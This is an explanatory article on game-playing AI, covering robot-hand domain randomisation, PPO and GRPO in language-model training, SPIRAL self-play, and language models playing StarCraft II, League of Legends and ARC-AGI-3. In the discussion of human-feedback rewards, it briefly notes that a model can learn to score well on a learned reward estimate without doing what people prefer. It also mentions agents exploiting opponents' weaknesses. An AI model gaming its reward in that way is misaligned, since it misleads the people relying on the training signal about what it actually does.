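A new method, automatic domain randomisation, set how much these properties varied. Training began in a single simulated world. The program then kept testing the policy at the edge of each property's range. If the policy did well at the highest friction so far, the program widened the friction range, and if it did badly, the program narrowed it. Like Tencent's curriculum of lineups, this started the agent on an easy version of the task. Policies that faced a wide range from the beginning learned more slowly.

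The method's benefit is clearest in a simpler task, turning a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times. OpenAI trained two policies for the same length of time, one with ranges chosen by engineers and one with ranges set automatically. The first did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes to the second's 40.5. On the real hand, however, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3.

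For the cube, an existing program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had only to carry out the moves. The network learned to handle a Rubik's cube, while conventional software solved the puzzle. OpenAI gave each policy ten trials on the real hand, all with the same scramble:

| Policy | How it sensed the cube's faces | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
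| Ranges chosen by engineers, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The full scramble required 26 quarter turns, the most that any position of the cube can need, and 17 flips to bring the right face to the top. If all 43 moves were equally hard, a 20 per cent chance of finishing would correspond to about 96 per cent reliability on each move. Two successes in ten trials are consistent with any true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent, calculated by the exact method that Tencent used for its matches.

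The best policy could still turn and flip the cube in some conditions it had never practised, such as when Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. They did not measure how much worse it performed in these conditions. They also report signs that the policy adapted during a trial, using its memory to learn how the cube in its hand behaved.

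Other changes did much more harm. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the paper on the original block-turning project, had concluded that existing deep reinforcement learning could solve real robotics problems that other methods could not. When Akkaya and colleagues ran that project's policy on their updated equipment, it averaged 4.0 successes, down from 18.8. They suspected that changes to the hand and its surroundings were responsible. Although the training method used for Dota 2 had also worked in robotics, the policy it produced performed much worse on the updated robot.

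### How PPO reached language models

PPO is now best known for training language models. Both OpenAI Five and later language-model projects built on the 2017 paper in which Schulman and colleagues introduced the algorithm, so PPO did not reach language models through Dota 2. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists OpenAI Five among PPO's successes. OpenAI Five showed that PPO works at a large scale, but this doesn't show that its success led anyone to choose PPO for language models.

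The algorithm needs little change to train language models. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) sets out the usual correspondence, in which the model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the situation, and the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) describes PPO as the predominant method for this kind of fine-tuning and cites 2022 work by Ouyang and colleagues, who trained models to follow instructions.

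Developers of reasoning models often use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but has no value function. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, explain how it works. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

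Suppose a model gives eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

GRPO avoids training a second network, but its credit assignment is less precise. If two solutions are identical until the last token, where one goes wrong, GRPO reinforces the shared steps in the correct solution and penalises the same steps in the wrong one. OpenAI Five's value function allowed finer credit assignment.

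*DAPO* (2025), a system for large-scale training, also starts from PPO's objective. It raises the upper limit on the probability ratio, so that training can make unlikely tokens more common sooner. With the usual limit of 1.2, the objective gives no extra benefit for raising a token's probability from 1 per cent to more than 1.2 per cent in one round of updates.

### Direct descent and mere resemblance

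Tencent's influence on language-model training is easier to document than OpenAI Five's. The standard PPO loss in verl, a software library for training language models, includes the second clip that Tencent developed for Honor of Kings. The default limit is 3, the value Tencent used, and the code's comments link to the paper by Ye and colleagues. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) also used the clip to train agents that play football games in different styles.

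The problem the second clip addresses also occurs in language models, for a different reason. Tencent was concerned about stale data, whereas with GRPO the advantage itself is unreliable. A useful step in a failed solution can receive a negative advantage, and without the second clip, nothing limits the size of the update that makes that step less likely.

Liu and Chen therefore tried a tighter version. For actions with a negative advantage, it is the same as Tencent's clip with a limit of 1.2 instead of 3, and they also limited updates for good actions that had become less likely. They tested it on three sets of competition maths problems, using a language model with 1.7 billion parameters:

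| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 10.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 17.5% | 49.7% |
| GRPO with the tighter clipping | 20.7% | 55.3% |

GRPO made the model more accurate but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. The tighter clipping avoided this loss and did better than Tencent's clip at its original setting. Tencent's idea was therefore useful in language models, but the limit chosen for Honor of Kings was not the best one there.

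Other similarities don't show that language-model training borrowed from game research. Like AlphaStar, many language models first imitate human examples and then improve through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitating model. verl can subtract this penalty from the reward, as DeepNash did in Stratego. But Vinyals and colleagues credit earlier research on distillation for AlphaStar's penalty, so both fields may have drawn on the same ideas. AlphaStar also took its method of choosing an action one part at a time from language modelling, where it was already standard.

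### Can simple games teach a language model to reason?

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. They then tested the models on eight sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions that were not part of the training.

A single model played both sides. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game. The team used a basic policy-gradient method rather than PPO. In place of a value function, it kept a running average, b, of the results for each game and each side:

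A = R − b

Subtracting each side's average score from its result corrects for games that favour one side. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a first-player win, scored as 1, counts for 0.6. The second player then averages −0.4, so a second-player win counts for 1.4. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on the reasoning tests fell.

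The table shows average scores on the eight tests. As a control, the team trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

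Self-play had the highest average every time, and the full training took 400 updates on eight GPUs. Practice at games improved results on non-game tasks, a kind of transfer that none of the three game agents showed.

Imitation alone produced more than half of the first model's 10.5-point gain. The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The first three were base models, which had learned mainly to predict text. Self-play may therefore have improved their scores partly by teaching them to use abilities they already had.

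The game results support this interpretation. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a program that moved at random. In Pig Dice, a game of chance that was not part of the training, it won 0.2 per cent of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before self-play and 99.8 per cent after. But an instruction-trained version of the model, which had not been trained on the games, won 97.6 per cent. Such a large change in a dice game probably has more to do with making valid moves than with strategy. Across six games, the instruction-trained version had an average win rate of 57.6 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for the self-play model.

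Other controls also support the result. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning, so playing games and receiving rewards was not enough. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the learner found ways to exploit it. In self-play, the opponent was a copy of the model and kept getting harder to beat, which is consistent with the argument for self-play in Dota 2.

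It is less clear what the models learned. Liu and colleagues used another language model to label styles of reasoning in the games and in maths solutions. It found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of games late in training and 71 per cent of maths solutions, but expected-value calculations in 78 per cent of games and only 28 per cent of solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they do not show that a habit learned in poker improved any particular answer. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. The main comparisons also leave out models given the same amount of reinforcement learning on maths problems, so they do not show whether games are a good use of the computation.

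### Four judgements on the game projects

OpenAI concluded that its Dota 2 project had shown the power of scale, and the robot hand results support this outside games. When the ranges of training conditions were set automatically, the policy that trained for months completed seven times as many moves as the one that trained for two weeks on a quarter of the hardware. But the benefit of more computation also depended on the kind of practice. On the block task, the two policies with equal training differed fivefold on the real hand because they had practised in different ranges of conditions.

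David Silver, who helped lead the AlphaStar team, and Richard Sutton raised a different limitation in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*: the games were closed problems with exact rewards. A Dota 2 match has fixed rules and a clear winner, and an agent can replay it millions of times at no risk. Few decisions in medicine or business are like that. Berner and colleagues accept much of this point, since their hypothesis requires a zero-sum contest and a simulator. The robot hand had an exact reward in simulation, but success there did not guarantee success on a real hand. Some problems outside games are also closed. Maths questions with answers that a program can check have exact rewards, which is why methods like GRPO suit them. PPO can also use human feedback, where the reward is only a learned estimate of what people prefer, although a model can then learn to score well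 on the estimate without doing what people prefer.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. A high score is therefore little guide to how well a system would learn something new. The paper proposes measuring how efficiently a system gains skill at unfamiliar tasks. The game agents do badly by this standard. OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play, and in the one-against-one tests by Wei and colleagues, a policy won no matches with some heroes it had not practised. The robot hand is a modest counterexample, since it adjusted during a trial, but only to variations on one task. The language models in *SPIRAL* improved on new tasks after very little play, but they began with a vast amount of knowledge from text,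 which is the other source of skill that Chollet describes.

In a 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the field's early focus on games a misstep. The argument is that an agent starting from random parameters has to learn everything from rewards, and most of what it learns is useful only in that game. A language model acquires broad knowledge first, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on. AlphaStar's dependence on human replays fits this argument, and so does *SPIRAL*, which started from language models rather than game agents. Little supports training from scratch on one game as a direct route to general ability, but it has a better record as a way to develop training methods. The robot hand used OpenAI Five's training system, and a fix for unstable learning in Honor of Kings is now a default setting in language-model software. It is impossible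 to test whether researchers would have found the same tools sooner by working on language from the start.

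## Can general-purpose models play these games, or games they have never seen?

*SPIRAL* had language models play simple games to improve their reasoning. Other researchers have connected language models to StarCraft II and League of Legends to test how well they play. By December 2026, general-purpose models could beat StarCraft II's built-in opponents and solve unfamiliar turn-based games in fewer moves than people. No published result shows a general-purpose model playing a real-time game at a professional level.

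### Connecting a language model to a real-time game

A language model needs software that translates between the game and text. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) introduced an interface called TextStarCraft II, which turns the state of the game into a written summary and the model's written reply into commands. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* points out that the model makes only high-level decisions, such as when to attack, while scripts work out the individual orders. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) kept the same commands but removed some of the detailed routines built into "attack" and "defend".

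Scripts make it hard to compare these agents with AlphaStar, which chose which units to command and where to send them. *LLM-PySC2* (2024) measured how much the simplified commands helped an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows its win rates over 12 games against each level of StarCraft II's built-in opponent:

| Commands | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
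| Simplified for both units and building | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Simplified for building only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simplified for units only | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the model had to place buildings itself, it often chose dangerous or impossible sites. Much of its apparent skill at level 4 therefore came from the interface.

Language models also take seconds to answer, while OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering several video games, pauses StarCraft II until the model answers. Most of the commercial models it tested won over half their games, but they did not have to make decisions in real time.

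Reading text instead of the screen matters less for the comparison, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also received data from the game software. An agent that works from screenshots has a harder task than they did, so its failures cannot be compared directly with their successes.

### StarCraft II: from level 5 to level 10

StarCraft II has ten built-in opponents. Level 7 is the strongest that plays fairly, and levels 8 to 10 cheat, for example by seeing more of the map. The level numbers are a safer guide than the names, because "Very Hard" is level 6 in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) and level 7 in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*.

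In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games at level 5 through TextStarCraft II. The older GPT-3.5 did better when its prompt included expert advice, winning 75 per cent of its games at level 6 and some at level 7 (*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model*, 2025).

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* removed the scripts and let the model give orders to individual units. One component plans in ordinary language, another turns the plan into commands, and checkers send back mistakes for correction. With a small 7-billion-parameter model, this system won 55 per cent of 60 games at level 7. Without the planner and the checkers, the same model won about one game in 60. Further training on good decisions from winning games raised the win rate to 73 per cent.

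*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) gave its agents a learned model of how the game would develop. At level 7, an agent with 8 billion parameters won none of its games without this model and 20 per cent with it. Adding summaries of past observations raised its win rate to 35 per cent.

In *JEV-Star* (2026), GPT-6 plans and a separate, faster controller called JEV carries out the plans. Together they won all four completed games against non-cheating opponents, including two at level 7. When JEV played without GPT-6, it reached the 20-minute limit without winning. Two wins at level 7 are too few to estimate a win rate, as with OpenAI Five's match against OG.

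Beating level 7 falls well short of what AlphaStar achieved. Its networks usually beat that opponent when they had only been trained to imitate people, and reinforcement learning then made them far stronger.

### Models that write the player

A model can also get around its slow answers by writing a program that plays for it. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to its low-level controls and an empty file, but no example code or human games to learn from. The agents wrote a program, tested it, studied its failures and revised it. The finished program then played without consulting the model, on maps and starting conditions that had not been used to develop it.

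| Model that wrote the programs | Level 7 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% (44 of 48 games) | 69% (33 of 48 games) |

GPT-6 Astra's best program won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. This is the strongest StarCraft II result so far for a general-purpose model.

In one session, for example, a program won a game only just before the time limit, so the coding agent replayed the match with extra measurements. It found that the army was wandering because the program had no record of where enemy buildings were. The agent added a systematic search of the map by several squads, and the next win took 67 per cent less time. That program won 14 of its 16 final games. AlphaStar used an LSTM to remember what it had seen, whereas here the coding agent identified the problem and wrote code to address it.

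Huang and Xiao did not test the programs against people. A built-in opponent is easier to prepare for than a person, because a coding agent can play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses to exploit, much as the Go attackers did with KataGo. The programs may have learned to beat these particular opponents rather than to play StarCraft II well. Those that GPT-6 Astra developed against the level 7 opponent won at most one of six games against the stronger level 10 version.

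### League of Legends from the screen

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested models in League of Legends, a five-against-five MOBA similar to Dota 2, under conditions close to a human player's. The models saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, and the game never paused. The 36 tasks included reaching level 4 within seven minutes and killing an enemy hero. Twenty-six tasks had no opposing heroes, and the other ten had beginner-difficulty bots as opponents. Two experienced players completed every task between them.

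| Model and reasoning effort | Tasks completed | Average response time | Responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 25.0% | 7.5 seconds | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 25.0% | 8.4 seconds | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 16.7% | 16.7 seconds | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 13.9% | 8.9 seconds | 43 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low | 5.6% | 2.8 seconds | 90 |

Nearly all the successes were in collecting gold, buying items or developing a hero. In 324 attempts, no model met a requirement to kill an enemy hero or help a teammate kill one.

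Slow responses explain part of this. OpenAI Five would have made about 56 decisions in the time GPT-6 Astra took for one response at low effort, although a response could contain several actions. Enemies had often moved by the time a model clicked on them. But speed alone would not be enough, because DeepSeek's model answered fastest and did worst.

There appear to be no published win rates for language models in full matches of Dota 2 or Honor of Kings.

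### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a much harder test for 2026, a match between Grok 5, which his company xAI was developing, and the best human League of Legends team. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports that, under his conditions, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor and could react and click no faster than a person. Musk said that Grok 5 would be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

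Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and that a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss the idea. T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he expected his team to win, according to Outlook Respawn.

There is no report that the match has taken place. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in early 2026 but had not done so by 7 December, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In November, Musk suggested Grok 5 might need another two or three months. An earlier version, Grok 4.8, was still in training that month (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026)).

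The proposed rules would have prevented most of the disputes over AlphaStar, since they covered vision and speed. They would also have made the task harder than the one OpenAI Five faced, and the *LOLPlay* results suggest that other general models are far from meeting them.

### One agent for many games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a single agent that follows instructions in many three-dimensional games. It sees video of the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). The team started with a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it first on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. Without this training, Gemini models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks in the training games, so general knowledge was not enough to control a character.

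The team tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In each, its task success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least sometimes in 26 of 50 types of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, compared with two for SIMA 1.

People playing for the first time completed 32 per cent of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team thinks SIMA 2's first attempts approach this level but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore poorly.

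The OpenAI Five and AlphaStar projects never attempted this kind of transfer, but the two new games have much in common with the training games, including gathering resources and crafting tools. Gemini's training data also probably included a lot about Minecraft. ASKA is a better test in that respect, because it was only released in 2024. The tasks are short, and combat remained one of the agent's weaker skills even in games it had trained on.

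SIMA 2 could also improve at a new game without human examples. In ASKA, a Gemini model scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. After several rounds, its score passed 50, the threshold for success, across a fixed set of tasks. The same kind of model scored the agent both in training and in the final evaluation, so the improvement needs an independent check.

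### Learning a new game from nothing

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game. Each game appears on a 64 × 64 grid with no instructions, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it takes. According to *Schema* (2026), each level has a human baseline and the penalty for exceeding it is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the organisers keep the rest for their own tests and competitions.

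Scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect within eight months. The table shows some of the highest in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6, September 2026 | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 99.1% |

ARC Prize tests models in a standard setup and in one adapted to each developer's models. The two differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled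 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with an earlier model. Some of the low scores therefore came from models losing track of what they had already worked out.

Vision may have been another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. But the text versions could not reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so they may have been easier.

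In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence that a general model can learn the rules of a new game from little experience. The test games were new, but their format was familiar because developers could practise on the public games. ARC-AGI-3 games are also turn-based and deterministic, so they don't test the quick reactions or hidden plans that matter in StarCraft II.

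### Practice in one game or knowledge from many

OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play to master Dota 2, and its skill was useful nowhere else. GPT-6 Astra can work out a new puzzle in fewer actions than a person, but only after vast training on other material, which the action count does not include.

The specialised agents acted several times a second and beat professionals, but tests with unfamiliar heroes suggest they would have struggled if the rules had changed much. General models cope with new rules, but they cannot yet beat a beginner bot in League of Legends when they have to act for themselves.

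Programs written by coding agents combine some of the strengths of both. Huang and Xiao also tested their method on an unpublished dungeon game they had written. The programs, which GPT-6 Astra developed in about an hour or less each, cleared 98 per cent of new dungeons. Programs that models wrote in one attempt, without trying the game, cleared 27 per cent at best, so practice mattered even for a model with broad knowledge.

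The same method already beats the strongest of StarCraft II's built-in cheating AIs. The next useful test would be to have one of those programs play people on Battle.net, under AlphaStar's limits on speed and vision, instead of an opponent it had practised against.
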